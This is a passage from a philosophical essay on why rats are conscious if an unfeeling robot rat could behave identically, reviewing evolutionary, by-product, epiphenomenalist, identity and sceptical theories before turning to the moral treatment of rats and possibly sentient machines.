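Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, suggest that consciousness began as an alarm. A body constantly corrects small changes in its temperature, water and oxygen, but these gradual corrections don't work well when something changes suddenly.

A simple rule shows the difference. Let e be the brain's estimate of the temperature at the rat's paw, s the latest signal, and w the weight the brain gives that signal. The brain updates its estimate by

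e ← e + w(s − e).

Suppose the estimate is 25°C and the rat steps on a surface at 65°C. With w = 0.1, the estimate rises only to 29°C after the first signal, and the paw stays where it is. An alarm sets w to 1, so the estimate jumps to 65°C and the rat leaps away.

Newen and Montemayor accept that such an alarm could work without consciousness. People pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the burn. They think the pain that comes afterwards has four further advantages:

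- it lasts, so the animal keeps away from the source
- it makes the animal rest the injured part, which helps the injury to heal
- it warns of harm in new situations for which the animal has no inborn reaction
- it lets the animal learn from a single event

They call this first kind of consciousness basic arousal and think it can occur without the cortex. The second kind, general alertness, evolved later and depends on the cortex in mammals. An alert animal can concentrate on one sight or sound among several, keep it in mind and learn more detailed facts about its surroundings. A third kind, reflexive consciousness, adds awareness of one's own mental states and helps with long-term planning.

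On this theory, a rat without a cortex should still guard a wound and learn from one painful event. It should have much more trouble following a light while ignoring a sound, then switching to the sound. Rats without a cortex do learn quickly to avoid shocks, which fits the first prediction. Their trouble with complicated tasks fits the second, but clumsiness and poor eyesight might also explain it.

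Newen and Montemayor rely partly on an experiment with anaesthetised macaques. When researchers stimulated the central lateral thalamus, a region deep in the brain, the monkeys woke up, and when the stimulation stopped, they lost consciousness again. While awake, they reacted to pain but couldn't do tasks that required focused attention. Newen and Montemayor take this to be basic arousal without general alertness. However, the monkeys still had a cortex, and the researchers say in their title that the thalamus affects consciousness by controlling the cortex, so the experiment doesn't show that arousal can occur without a cortex.

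The four advantages don't clearly depend on feeling either. Injured tissue can keep sending signals for days, and those signals could stop a rat from putting weight on its paw even if the rat didn't feel them. A machine can also store a single harmful event and avoid anything similar. Newen and Montemayor point out that people born unable to feel pain tend to die young. But many of these people lack the nerve fibres that carry the signals, so their early deaths don't show what would happen to someone who had the signals without the pain.

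### Feelings as a way of making decisions

Grinde (2024), in *Consciousness Makes Sense in the Light of Evolution*, gives feelings a similar role but dates their origin to about 320 million years ago, in the early amniotes, the group that now consists of reptiles, birds and mammals. Ginsburg and Jablonka put the first conscious animals much earlier, in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Rats would have inherited consciousness on either account.

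In Grinde's account, the simplest animals had reflexes, in which a single circuit handled everything from sensation to movement. Later brains divided the work into stages. Some circuits compared options, and others, which he calls motivators, pushed the animal to carry out the chosen one. Motivators were unconscious at first and gradually developed into feelings.

He thinks this happened on land because temperature and water supply vary more there. Amniotes were larger than insects and took longer to reproduce, so they couldn't adapt as quickly by evolving new reflexes. They needed a brain that could deal with unfamiliar conditions, and feelings let them compare very different options on a single scale.

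As evidence, Grinde reports that reptiles, birds and mammals respond to danger with a faster heartbeat and a higher temperature, and that fish and amphibians don't. He also expects conscious animals to be less predictable, so two rats in the same situation, or one rat on different days, should often behave differently. Rats do vary like this, but an unconscious system would too if its decisions depended on many changing factors. The drug-seeking zebrafish are also a problem for his theory, because fish aren't amniotes.

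Grinde connects decisions with consciousness because he thinks programmers can reproduce everything a brain does except true feelings. Even if he is right about feelings, programmers can write a program that weighs options on one scale. So he still has to explain why evolution couldn't produce the weighing without the feelings.

### Why would any of this feel like something?

Flanagan and Polger raised this objection to the proposals of their time. One proposal was that the brain does many things at once and uses the stream of consciousness to send only the most important information to a control centre. They replied that this explains why the brain selects information, but not why the selected information is conscious. They made the same argument about desire. A male luna moth follows a female's scent for miles, but a sensor that detected the chemical without experiencing smell or lust could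 guide it just as well.

The objection applies to the newer proposals too. A common scale can be a set of numbers, and an alarm can be a change in w from 0.1 to 1. Grinde's motivators already pushed animals to act while they were unconscious. The proposals explain why a rat needs to compare its needs, react to danger and learn from injury, but not why any of this feels like something to the rat.

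Functionalists reply that the objection treats the feeling as something extra. Physicists explained the heat of a gas as the motion of its molecules, which left no separate heat to explain. If pain is a state that signals injury, lasts as long as the injury does and changes what the animal does next, whatever explains why that state evolved also explains why pain evolved. Fitch and colleagues make a similar comparison with life, which people once attributed to a vital spark and biologists now explain by many ordinary processes.

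They add that if experience has a function nothing else can perform, a creature without experience couldn't behave like a conscious one, so zombies would be impossible. That is true, but experience could still be useful even if something else could perform the same function.

The functionalist still has to say which process is the feeling. If any system that weighs its needs on one scale has feelings, a robot following a few lines of arithmetic has them. A machine that passed every test would probably have them too, so there would be no unfeeling robot rat to explain. If feelings require something closer to the way a rat's brain weighs its needs, an unfeeling robot rat is possible, and experience could be one of several ways to do the weighing. But functionalists who take this second view need a reason to think the details of how the brain does it matter.

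Biological naturalists have their own reason for treating a rat differently from a robot. In the special issue, Jacques Singer and Antonio Damasio point out that many of the nerve fibres that carry signals from inside the body lack myelin, the fatty layer that insulates other fibres. They suggest that feelings come from the close contact this allows between the nerves and the body's chemistry. Fitch and colleagues call the idea provocative and note that these fibres still either fire fully or not at all, somewhat like digital switches. Contact with the body's chemistry might make the signals richer, but that doesn't explain why they are felt.

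### Was consciousness the cheapest solution a brain could reach?

Some people think evolution produced consciousness because an unconscious brain with the same abilities would have needed more energy, more wiring or a bigger change to what animals already had. The wiring argument is easiest to make for a common scale that the brain uses to compare needs. Without one, the brain would have to compare every pair of needs separately, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n needs, or 45 for ten needs and 190 for twenty. With a common scale, it would only have to convert each need once. But an unfelt scale would save just as much wiring, so the argument doesn't explain why the scale would be felt.

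Grinde thinks consciousness takes a lot of time and resources. He reports that a reflex can take 20 milliseconds, while the brain needs 300 or more to make something conscious. Conscious thought can also deal with only one thing at a time. He says he can easily imagine unconscious systems for advanced behaviour that would be faster and use fewer resources. But a reflex doesn't have to weigh food against the risk of being caught by a cat. A fair test would compare two brains that can both do everything a rat does, one conscious and the other not, and nobody has such a pair.

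Figures for energy have the same weakness. According to Grinde, the human brain uses about 20% of the body's oxygen, and its energy use falls to 60–70% of the normal level under anaesthesia. If that drop came entirely from losing consciousness, consciousness would use 6–8% of the body's oxygen. The true figure is probably lower, because anaesthesia also suppresses a great deal of unconscious activity. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to grow the brain circuits, and it doesn't show how much an unconscious replacement would use.

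Biologists sometimes infer that a trait is an adaptation because it is complex and uses a lot of energy or other resources, since natural selection would probably have removed it if it did nothing useful. Mikhalevich says we don't yet have independent evidence that consciousness is complex or uses a lot of resources. If it does turn out to use a lot, it could still be the most efficient way to get a certain result. For example, growing fur takes energy, but it may take less than shivering all winter.

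What evolution had to work with may matter more. On Newen and Montemayor's account, animals already had unconscious reactions to danger, and pain developed as an addition to them. The switch in Sritriratanarak and Garcia's account was probably a smaller change than a second set of circuits for imagining. In both cases, an engineer could start again with a different design, but natural selection had to modify existing animals. Both accounts are plausible, but neither comes with evidence that evolution couldn't have produced the unconscious alternatives.

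If consciousness evolved separately in several groups of animals, that would be some evidence that it can evolve easily from different starting points. Ginsburg and Jablonka think it did. Grinde thinks it probably evolved only once and calls feelings "a peculiar quirk of evolution". Even if consciousness evolved several times, that wouldn't show that unconscious solutions are hard to reach, because other lineages might have evolved those. To count how often each kind of solution evolved, researchers would need to know which animals are conscious.

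Moncoucy and colleagues accept that unconscious systems could in principle do everything they attribute to feelings. But they think this would have required a different evolutionary history or is pure speculation, and they conclude that it is only a logical possibility. That conclusion is too strong, because evolution could have taken another course without breaking any law of nature, and an engineer building a robot rat doesn't have to follow the course it took.

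## Could consciousness in rats have no function, or be absent?

Consciousness may not help rats at all. The proposals about what it evolved to do all assume that it helps them, even if an engineer could get the same result in other ways. But it might be a by-product of something useful, like the redness of blood. Blood is red because of the chemistry that lets it carry oxygen, and the redness itself does nothing for a rat. Consciousness might also have no effects, be identical to a process in the rat's brain, or be absent from rats.

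### A by-product of a useful brain

Biologists call a trait a by-product, or spandrel, if it exists only because it came with something that natural selection favoured. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin took the word "spandrel" from architecture in 1979. When a dome rests on arches, there are tapering spaces between the arches, and artists have painted some of these so finely that the spaces seem to exist for the paintings. A biological example is the navel, which is what remains of the umbilical cord after the cord has served its use.

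Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, suggest that complex brains helped animals survive and that consciousness arose as a by-product. It might arise from having enough tightly connected parts, or from processing information in a certain way. In either case, a law of nature would make any such system conscious, but consciousness would add nothing to what the system could do.

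Having many neurons can't be enough by itself to make a brain conscious. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain, yet people born without one are conscious. How neurons are connected may matter more, because the cerebellum has few of the feedback loops that link areas of the cortex.

In Rosenthal's version of higher-order theory, a thought about having a sensation makes that sensation conscious. Young animals have to learn which sights go with which sounds and touches, and in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, Rosenthal (2025) argues that they can do this only by having simple thoughts about their own sensations. These thoughts are useful because they connect the senses. They also make the sensations conscious, but in his view that adds little or no further benefit.

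A harmful by-product can spread if it comes with a greater benefit. Robinson and colleagues imagine a species whose useful horns are bright white, which attracts predators. Suppose the horns increase an animal's offspring by 5% and their whiteness reduces them by 2%. White horns will still spread if the animals can't grow any other kind. But if a mutation produces brown horns, animals with those will have more offspring and eventually replace the rest. So if consciousness is at all harmful to rats, it must come with a greater benefit, and either the two can't be separated or no mutation has ever separated them.

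Robinson and colleagues also consider the possibility that consciousness is an accident that spread by chance, as they think eye colours and blood types did. In that case, GRat44 might have been conscious while the rat in the next cage was not. This is hard to believe of a trait that has lasted so long. Fish that live in dark caves, where eyes don't help them, tend to lose their eyes over many generations. If consciousness had done nothing for a hundred million years, and depended on genes that did nothing else, mutations should have ruined it too. This objection doesn't apply if consciousness is an unavoidable by-product of a useful process, because selection would preserve that process and consciousness with it.

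Robinson and colleagues think a trait is a better candidate for a by-product if nobody can say what it was good for or how selection could have produced it. Consciousness fits this description, but so does any trait that biologists don't yet understand, so a useful trait could be mistaken for a by-product. For example, people long thought it was an unfortunate accident that the nerve fibres in our eyes run in front of the retina. Robinson and colleagues themselves say most researchers now think this arrangement helps certain cells collect the light that sets the body's clock.

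Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, tried to show that consciousness is an adaptation without saying what it is for. Several brain systems have to cooperate to combine sights, sounds and touches into one experience, and such complexity is usually a sign of natural selection. But the systems that combine the senses could be complex and useful even if the experience they produce is a by-product.

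To test the by-product view, researchers would have to remove consciousness from a process and see whether it still worked. Some epileptic seizures seem to come close to such a test. People having complex partial seizures may go on driving or playing the piano, apparently without being conscious, but they seem unable to make important decisions or form new plans. This suggests that people need consciousness for planning, although the seizure may disrupt experience and planning separately.

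A better test would compare how much people learn from things they consciously see and things they don't, after matching the strength of the brain's signals. Rosenthal notes that these signals are usually stronger for conscious perceptions. If people still learned more from what they consciously saw, that would count against the by-product view, while the loss of that advantage would support it. But if a law of nature makes a certain process conscious whenever it occurs, nobody can remove the consciousness and leave that process running.

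### Huxley's conscious automata

By-products can have effects, as the sound of a heartbeat does, but epiphenomenalists deny that experience has any. Thomas Huxley argued for this view using experiments on frogs and the case of a soldier with a brain injury. He compared experience to an engine's steam whistle, which has no effect on how the engine runs.

Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, began with the philosopher René Descartes, who thought that animals were machines without consciousness. Descartes observed that people throw out their hands when they fall, without deciding to. He asked why light reflected from a wolf shouldn't make a sheep run away just as mechanically.

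Huxley thought later experiments had made this view much easier to defend. A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing in his feet, but his legs still pull back when someone tickles his soles. If an experimenter severs a frog's spinal cord and puts acid on its side below the cut, the frog wipes off the acid with its foot. If the experimenter holds that leg, the frog eventually uses the other one. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain can swim, keep its balance on a slowly turning hand and jump around a book in its way.

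The soldier was a French sergeant with a bullet wound to the head. For four years he had attacks lasting 15 to 30 hours. During an attack he walked about, dressed, ate and smoked, but he didn't react to pins or electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. During one attack he began a letter asking his general for a medal. His doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, and the sergeant kept writing on the next one. The fifth sheet had only his signature on it. He then appeared to read it over, and he added corrections where the missing words would have been.

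Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant felt nothing. Unlike Descartes, he thought animals were probably conscious. But he saw no evidence that their consciousness ever caused them to move, and he thought the same was true of people.

His evidence doesn't support such a general conclusion. He wrote that the frog walks, hops and swims "quite as well without consciousness", but by his own account a frog without the front of its brain will starve rather than feed itself. The sergeant bumped into obstacles in unfamiliar places. These cases suggest that some actions don't need consciousness, but they don't show that an animal can look for food without it.

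William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, objected that Huxley's argument, that the brain may act intelligently without consciousness if the spinal cord does, works just as well in reverse. If the brain acts intelligently because it is conscious, the spinal cord may have a little consciousness too.

Modern philosophers have an argument for epiphenomenalism that doesn't depend on frogs:

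1. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
2. If one cause is enough to produce an event, nothing separate from it also causes that event.
3. Experience is not physical.
4. So experience causes no physical events, including a rat's movements.

When a rat jumps away from a hot surface, signals in its nerves are enough to contract its muscles, which leaves nothing for a non-physical pain to cause. The second premise has exceptions, such as when two bullets from a firing squad hit a prisoner at once and either alone would have killed him. But it would be odd if everything a rat did had two sufficient causes. Robinson and colleagues point out that anyone who accepts the conclusion must also regard consciousness as a by-product or an accident, because natural selection can't favour something that has no effects.

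### Why do harmful things hurt?

The argument that *Quanta and Qualia* makes from the match between feelings and their usefulness goes back at least to James. William Robinson (2014), in *James’s Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows. (He is not the Robinson who wrote about by-products.)

1. What benefits an animal mostly feels pleasant to it, and what harms it mostly feels unpleasant.
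2. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this match.
3. If feelings don't affect behaviour, nothing explains it.
4. So the view that feelings affect behaviour is better than the view that they don't.

If feelings affect behaviour, an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes, so few of its kind would survive. If feelings don't affect behaviour, an animal could find burning delightful and breathing agonising but still behave normally and leave as many offspring as any other, so natural selection couldn't eliminate these feelings.

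There are exceptions to the match, such as the pleasure of getting drunk. James thought the exceptions involved things that aren't essential to life or that few animals encounter. Citing the physiologist Adolf Fick, he said that if every river ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or be able to drink it safely. Klein's *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* emphasises that James thought the patterns of our most vital pleasures and pains are inborn. So we can't explain the match by saying that each animal learns to enjoy whatever turns out to be good for it.

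James also argued that people hardly notice their habitual actions but are intensely conscious when they hesitate before a dangerous leap. He thought a complex brain was unpredictable, like a set of dice, and that consciousness loaded the dice in the animal's favour. This is weaker evidence than the match between feelings and benefits, because hesitation presumably involves more brain activity than habit, and even a feeling with no effects might be more intense when the brain is more active.

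An epiphenomenalist can reply to the main argument by denying the third premise. Suppose a law of nature makes any brain state unpleasant if it drives an animal away from something. Selection would then favour states that drive animals away from fire, and the unpleasantness would come with them. The coincidence would then be much smaller. If ten kinds of vital experience were each pleasant or unpleasant at random, the chance that all ten would match is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. If a single law covers all ten, and the opposite law was equally likely, the chance is 1 in 2. But the epiphenomenalist still has to explain why there is one law rather than ten unrelated ones.

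The second premise is also open to attack. Corabi (2014), in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, claims to refute every argument of this kind. William Robinson explains one of his points, about the laws that connect feelings with behaviour. Pain makes us avoid things and pleasure attracts us, but we can imagine a world in which these laws are the other way round:

| | Pain repels and pleasure attracts | Pain attracts and pleasure repels |
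|---|---|---|
| Fire hurts | The animal avoids fire and lives. | The animal walks into the fire and dies. |
| Fire feels good | The animal walks into the fire and dies. | The animal avoids fire and lives. |

Selection removes the animals that die, but the survivors in the right-hand column feel pleasure when they touch fire. So selection can explain why fire hurts, but only if pain already repels animals. It can't explain why pain repels them, because that link is a law of nature, and laws of nature don't evolve.

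Robinson finds a similar difficulty for those who think feelings are physical. Suppose scientists discover that unpleasantness is a certain brain event. We can imagine them finding instead that this event is pleasure, with the neurons and behaviour unchanged. The physicalist therefore hasn't explained why the event that keeps us away from fire is unpleasant.

I think many functionalists would agree that the best defence of James is that a feeling that attracted animals would not be pain. If part of what makes a feeling unpleasant is that it drives an animal away, the cases in the right-hand column of the table are impossible, and selection can explain the match after all.

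Wright's *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* (2024) also defends James's argument against several critics, including Robinson. Robinson doesn't think the argument forces anyone to give up epiphenomenalism, but he calls it formidable because epiphenomenalists must explain the match or show that their rivals can't explain it either.

In rats the match is hard to check, because we mostly judge that something is unpleasant to them by whether they avoid it.

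### What if pain is a process in the brain?

Identity theorists think each kind of experience is a kind of brain process, just as the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules. If they are right, a rat's pain is a brain process, so it has whatever effects that process has, and it is pointless to ask why the pain accompanies the process.

The puzzle about rats then becomes an ordinary biological question about why that process evolved. It could have evolved because it kept rats away from harm. But as Robinson and colleagues note, the identity theory doesn't require this, and the process could itself be a by-product.

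The identity theory is harder to apply to a robot rat. If the process that the theory identifies with pain has to involve particular kinds of neurons in the cingulate cortex and the regions connected to it, the robot feels no pain, because it has no such neurons, however convincingly it guards its paw. But an octopus has no cingulate cortex either, so it wouldn't feel pain in the way rats do. An identity theorist could define the process more broadly, as any process that registers an injury, lasts as long as the injury does and changes what the animal wants. Under that definition, octopuses could have the process, but robots could too.

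The identity theory leaves open which description is right. Experiments on people and rats can't easily show which it is, because both species have the particular neurons and the broader pattern. The robot's behavior wouldn't show it either, because it would be the same whichever description was correct.

Some identity theorists would say that asking why N is pain and the robot's process isn't makes no more sense than asking why water is H₂O. But chemists can explain from the structure of H₂O why water flows, freezes and dissolves salt, while nobody can yet explain from a description of N why it should hurt. So the theory may remove the question of why rats have pain in addition to N, but it doesn't settle whether a machine without N would lack pain.

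Panpsychists think that experience is a basic feature of matter, like mass or electric charge, so it did not have to evolve. They still have to explain how the experience of individual particles combines into a rat's experience, and whether it would combine the same way in a robot.

### Are rats conscious at all?

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent much of his career studying how rats learn to react to threats, and came to doubt that his experiments were about fear. In 2012 he proposed the term "survival circuits" for the brain systems that detect and respond to dangers and opportunities. When a rat hears a tone that has come before shocks, one of these circuits makes it freeze, raises its blood pressure and releases stress hormones. People have similar circuits. But threatening pictures can cause bodily reactions in people who say they saw nothing, and some people with damage to the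 amygdala, an important part of the circuit, have still panicked after breathing air rich in carbon dioxide.

LeDoux thinks that conscious fear needs more than a survival circuit. In his view, it depends on areas of the cortex that interpret what is happening to us, including parts of the prefrontal cortex that rats lack. If he is right, a freezing rat might feel nothing that we would call fear. His evidence shows that freezing is a poor sign of fear, but it doesn't show that rats have no experience. A rat could have a simpler unpleasant feeling without being able to interpret it as fear.

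The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a more general reason for doubt. When two lights in different places flash in quick succession, people often see a single light moving between them. The brain has no evidence of movement until the second light flashes. People may have seen the first light standing still and then forgotten it, or the brain may have revised the scene before they saw anything. Dennett thought there was no fact about which of these happened, because nothing in people's experience could decide between them.

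Dennett concluded that there is nothing more to being conscious of something than its effects on what we later do, say and remember. Speech is the most important of these effects, and animals can't speak. An animal trained to press a button when it sees a light might be responding to something it sees unconsciously. Dennett therefore thought that animals were probably never in conscious states.

Rosenthal agrees with Dennett that we should start with the best theory of human consciousness and then apply it to animals. But he points out that most conscious experiences don't affect behaviour, and many leave no memory. A report is evidence that someone is aware of an experience, but the experience can be conscious without the report. On Rosenthal's own theory, rats probably have conscious perceptions, because they too have to connect their senses, but probably not conscious thoughts, which he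 thinks depend on language. A rat might consciously smell cheese without consciously thinking about where the cheese is.

The argument about perceptions depends on the claim that animals need thoughts about their sensations in order to connect those sensations. Rosenthal considers the objection that a rat might just learn which properties of objects go together, for example that things with a certain smell feel soft. He replies that the rat knows about those properties only through its sensations. But a brain can use a signal without having a thought about it. A robot that stores a smell and a sound together uses signals this way, and a rat might too.

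Rosenthal also describes Helen, a monkey who learned to move around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in mid-air after surgeons removed her primary visual cortex. He takes her vision to have been entirely unconscious, because people with the same damage say they can't see. If so, even fluent and flexible behaviour doesn't prove that an animal sees consciously. But his view of Helen relies on monkey brains being similar to human ones. If that similarity is evidence that her vision was unconscious, it is also evidence that a monkey with an undamaged brain sees consciously, as people do.

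Animals can't talk, so Rosenthal suggests testing for unconscious perception and looking for cases that fail the test. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys indicated that nothing had appeared when a stimulus was in the damaged half of their visual field, even though they could often locate it if they had to choose a place. They never indicated that nothing had appeared when a stimulus was in the healthy half, and Rosenthal infers that they saw those stimuli consciously.

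He proposes similar experiments on change blindness, the failure to notice an obvious change in a scene, which researchers have found in pigeons and chimpanzees. A rat could learn to choose one hole if a pattern had changed and another if it hadn't. If it sometimes chose "no change" when its other behaviour showed that its brain had registered one, that would be a sign of unconscious perception. The experiment would be worth doing, but it couldn't settle whether rats are conscious. A simple machine could use weak signals to guess where something was, but report that something was there only when the signals were strong. It would show the same pattern as the rat, and we wouldn't infer that its strong signals were conscious.

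### Could there be no fact of the matter?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers once argued that most animals are not conscious, but in his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds* he argued that there is often no fact about whether they are. He accepts the global workspace theory. Other animals lack some of the systems that receive the human brain's broadcasts, such as the one for speech, so their broadcasts may reach fewer systems.

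Carruthers thinks that if scientists discovered exactly what a rat's brain broadcasts and which systems receive it, they would have nothing left to discover about whether the rat is conscious, because consciousness is not an extra property on top of the broadcasting. We learn what consciousness is from our own case, and our concept of it doesn't settle how similar to ours another creature's workspace must be for that creature to count as conscious. Similarly, a virus has some features of living things and lacks others, and once biologists know everything it does, there may be no hidden fact about whether it is alive.

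Many people find it hard to accept that there might be no fact about whether a rat feels pain. The pain might be faint or simple, but it seems that the rat must either feel something or feel nothing. Carruthers thinks this conviction comes from imagining consciousness as a light that is either on or off inside the animal. His explanation works only if the global workspace theory, or something like it, is true. If consciousness instead depends on a process that rats and people fully share, then it is a fact that rats are conscious.

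### The case that rats are conscious

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at New York University. Andrews and Birch organised it with the philosopher Jeff Sebo. The signatories see strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds. They also think it is a realistic possibility in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They don't claim certainty or commit themselves to any one theory.

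The declaration shows that many experts disagree with Dennett, but the number of signatures isn't a reply to his argument or LeDoux's. Rosenthal would object that much of the evidence comes from behaviour, which can't be used to distinguish conscious from unconscious states. The evidence from brains and ancestry is less open to this objection.

Huxley used this evidence against Descartes. He thought it unlikely that something as complex as consciousness had appeared suddenly in humans, with no simpler form before it. He added that other animals have a less developed form of the part of the brain on which human consciousness seems to depend. We now know that rats are closer relatives of ours than dogs are, so anyone who thinks dogs are conscious because they are related to us has at least as much reason to think rats are. Rats also have a cortex, thalamus and hippocampus connected in broadly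 the same way as ours. General anaesthetics make rats unresponsive at concentrations close to those that make people lose consciousness.

James's warning that continuity can support either conclusion applies here too, because some unconscious processes in people also have counterparts in rats. Whether continuity favors consciousness in rats depends on whether human consciousness relies on brain structures that rats share. LeDoux thinks it relies partly on areas of the prefrontal cortex that rats lack. But people with severe prefrontal damage usually remain conscious, although the damage rarely destroys the whole area, and researchers dispute what these cases show. The mild effects of decortication in rats are another reason to doubt the inference from people to rats, since the cortex seems to matter less to rats than to us.

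Even so, rats are more likely to be conscious than not. The sceptics have to suppose that consciousness depends on one of the relatively few things that distinguish our brains from theirs, and nobody has established that it does. If the sceptics are right, the same puzzle arises for whichever animals first became conscious, perhaps early primates or humans.

| | The rat | The robot rat | Why are rats conscious if they don't need to be? |
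|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness is a by-product | Conscious, but not because consciousness was useful to its ancestors. | Conscious if it contains the process that brings consciousness with it. | Selection favoured the process, and consciousness came too. |
| Consciousness has no effects | Conscious, but its feelings never change what it does. | Could behave identically with or without feelings. | Laws of nature connect feelings with brain processes. The match between feelings and benefits still needs explaining. |
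| Consciousness is a brain process | Conscious, because it has the process. | Conscious only if it has the same process, which depends on how broadly we describe it. | The only question is why the process evolved. |
| Rats are not conscious | Not conscious. | Could match the rat without consciousness, as the rat itself does without it. | They aren't conscious, so the question applies only to animals that are. |
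| There is no fact of the matter | Neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. | The same may be true of it if it has only part of a workspace like ours. | The question wrongly assumes that rats are definitely conscious. |

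## How should rats and machines that behave like them be treated?

If rats can suffer, people have a reason not to hurt them, whatever suffering evolved to do. Philosophers call a creature a moral patient if it matters morally for its own sake, and most agree that sentience is enough to make it one. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) explains that pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter directly to whoever has them. A creature that has them can be better or worse off, and we have a duty not to make it worse off needlessly.

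What the robot rat adds to this depends on whether we know that it is unconscious.

### If unfeeling robot rats were possible

Suppose scientists somehow established that a machine could do everything a rat does without feeling anything. A rat's pain would still be just as bad, because how it feels to the rat is what makes it bad. Even if Huxley was right that experience has no effects, a rat with a crushed paw would still be in pain. The discovery could affect what we owe rats only by making us less sure that they feel anything. But much of the evidence that they do comes from their brains and ancestry, which the machine does not share.

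The discovery would matter more for machines. Long and colleagues mention the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks we should treat something as a moral patient if its behaviour is equivalent to that of other moral patients. Anyone who thinks moral standing requires feeling would have to give up that rule, because the robot would behave exactly like a rat but feel nothing. We would need to know how a machine worked before deciding whether its limp mattered.

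Engineers could also build a machine that searches collapsed buildings with a rat's agility but cannot suffer. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), citing Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, similarly recommends that we avoid designing AI systems whose moral standing is unclear.

But engineers could know that an unfeeling design exists without knowing which design it is. Long and colleagues warn that companies might build conscious systems by accident, because several theories connect consciousness with abilities that engineers want anyway, such as a system's ability to model its own thinking. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes asking instead whether a machine has valence, meaning something that works like pleasure or pain, arguing that this question is tractable and the one about consciousness isn't. A machine without valence presumably couldn't suffer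 even if it was conscious. This could be a useful rule for a program that reads X-rays, but it is little help with a robot rat, which needs valence to seek food and avoid shocks. Its builders would still have to find out whether that valence felt like anything.

The makers of a robot that behaves like a rat might try to make sure that any feelings it had were pleasant. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes a dispute about whether it is permissible to create AI systems that are willing servants. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks it is, and Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. A robot that loved crawling through rubble would not complain about its work, but only because its makers had decided what it would love.

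### The competence standard and Birch's centrism

Nobody knows whether a robot rat would feel anything. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it. The owner of a robot rat would have to decide how to treat it while philosophers still disagreed.

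Guitchounts proposes a rule for such decisions, which he calls the competence standard. It relies on Chalmers's distinction between the "easy" problems of consciousness, such as explaining how a brain tells colours apart or stores memories, and the "hard" problem of why any of this feels like something. Under the standard, we should treat an AI system as potentially conscious when it shows robust competence across the whole range of abilities that the easy problems concern. Guitchounts ranks them roughly as follows:

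- at the bottom, telling stimuli apart, combining the senses, controlling movement and retrieving memories
- in the middle, attention, working memory and learning from experience
- near the top, persistent goals, emotional dynamics, continuous learning and genuine self-awareness

Guitchounts imagines an office robot on wheels that predicts what its camera will see as it moves. Someone sends it for a soda, and it plans a route to the fridge. If the fridge is empty, the robot registers the error and works out what to do next. Guitchounts would extend moral consideration to this robot because we can't know that it isn't conscious. He doesn't claim that his standard detects consciousness. Under it, more competent systems deserve more consideration, and he sets no threshold.

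A robot rat would have a stronger claim to consideration than the office robot because it would pursue its own goals for years and keep learning until it wore out. Only its self-awareness would be in doubt, as it is for real rats, so by this standard it deserves about as much consideration as a rat.

Birch, who calls his position centrist, thinks we should take two problems seriously at once. One is that people will credit machines with human-like feelings that the machines are only mimicking. The other is that machines might develop forms of consciousness very unlike ours, and we don't understand consciousness well enough to rule this out.

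The two views differ about a robot rat that learned from recordings of real rats and now limps on a damaged leg. Under the competence standard, its owner has a reason to repair the leg, much as she would have a reason to treat a real rat's. On Birch's view, the limp is almost no evidence of pain because of the gaming problem, but the owner can't conclude that the robot feels nothing. If it does have experiences, it might find something unrelated to the leg unpleasant, such as training, and then repairing the leg wouldn't help it.

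Guitchounts could reply that his standard is harder to fake than a test for signs of pain, since a robot can copy a grimace without being in pain, but one that has learned from recordings to find food really does find it. That is true, but the owner wants to know whether the robot suffers, and competence is an uncertain guide to that. Guitchounts says we already treat intelligence as a proxy for the capacity to suffer, since a creature that can remember or anticipate pain arguably suffers more. He calls this a choice humanity has made, not an objective truth. The proxy may also be wrong in some cases. For example, a rat may suffer more from an injection than a person does, because the rat can't know that it will be over in a second.

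Birch's position fits the evidence better because it takes account of how the robot came to limp, but it gives the owner less guidance. Her own reactions won't help much. Long and colleagues report that people more readily see a mind in things that have eyes or move at about human speed, and less readily when they profit from using the thing or think about its mechanism. Fur has nothing to do with feeling, but a furry robot rat would probably get more sympathy than the same network running a simulated rat on a server.

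### The cost of each mistake

Birch told 80,000 Hours about Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors thought she was in a vegetative state and treated her as though she needed no pain relief. But she was aware of what was happening, and after she recovered she wrote a harrowing account of it.

Guitchounts thinks denying moral standing to a conscious being is worse than granting it to an unconscious mimic, so we should err towards granting it. Long and colleagues think this is often right for animals but too simple for AI, where either mistake could be grave. If people cared for vast numbers of machines that had no moral standing, they might neglect people and animals who needed help. They might also give the machines legal and political rights, which the machines could use against human interests.

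Invented numbers show how the first danger arises. Suppose a laboratory can spare either 100 rats or 1,000 copies of a robot rat from a painful experiment. Its director is 90% confident that rats feel pain and 10% confident that the robots do, and she thinks the pain would be equally bad in each. The expected number of sufferers spared is

- 100 × 0.9 = 90 if she spares the rats
- 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 if she spares the robots.

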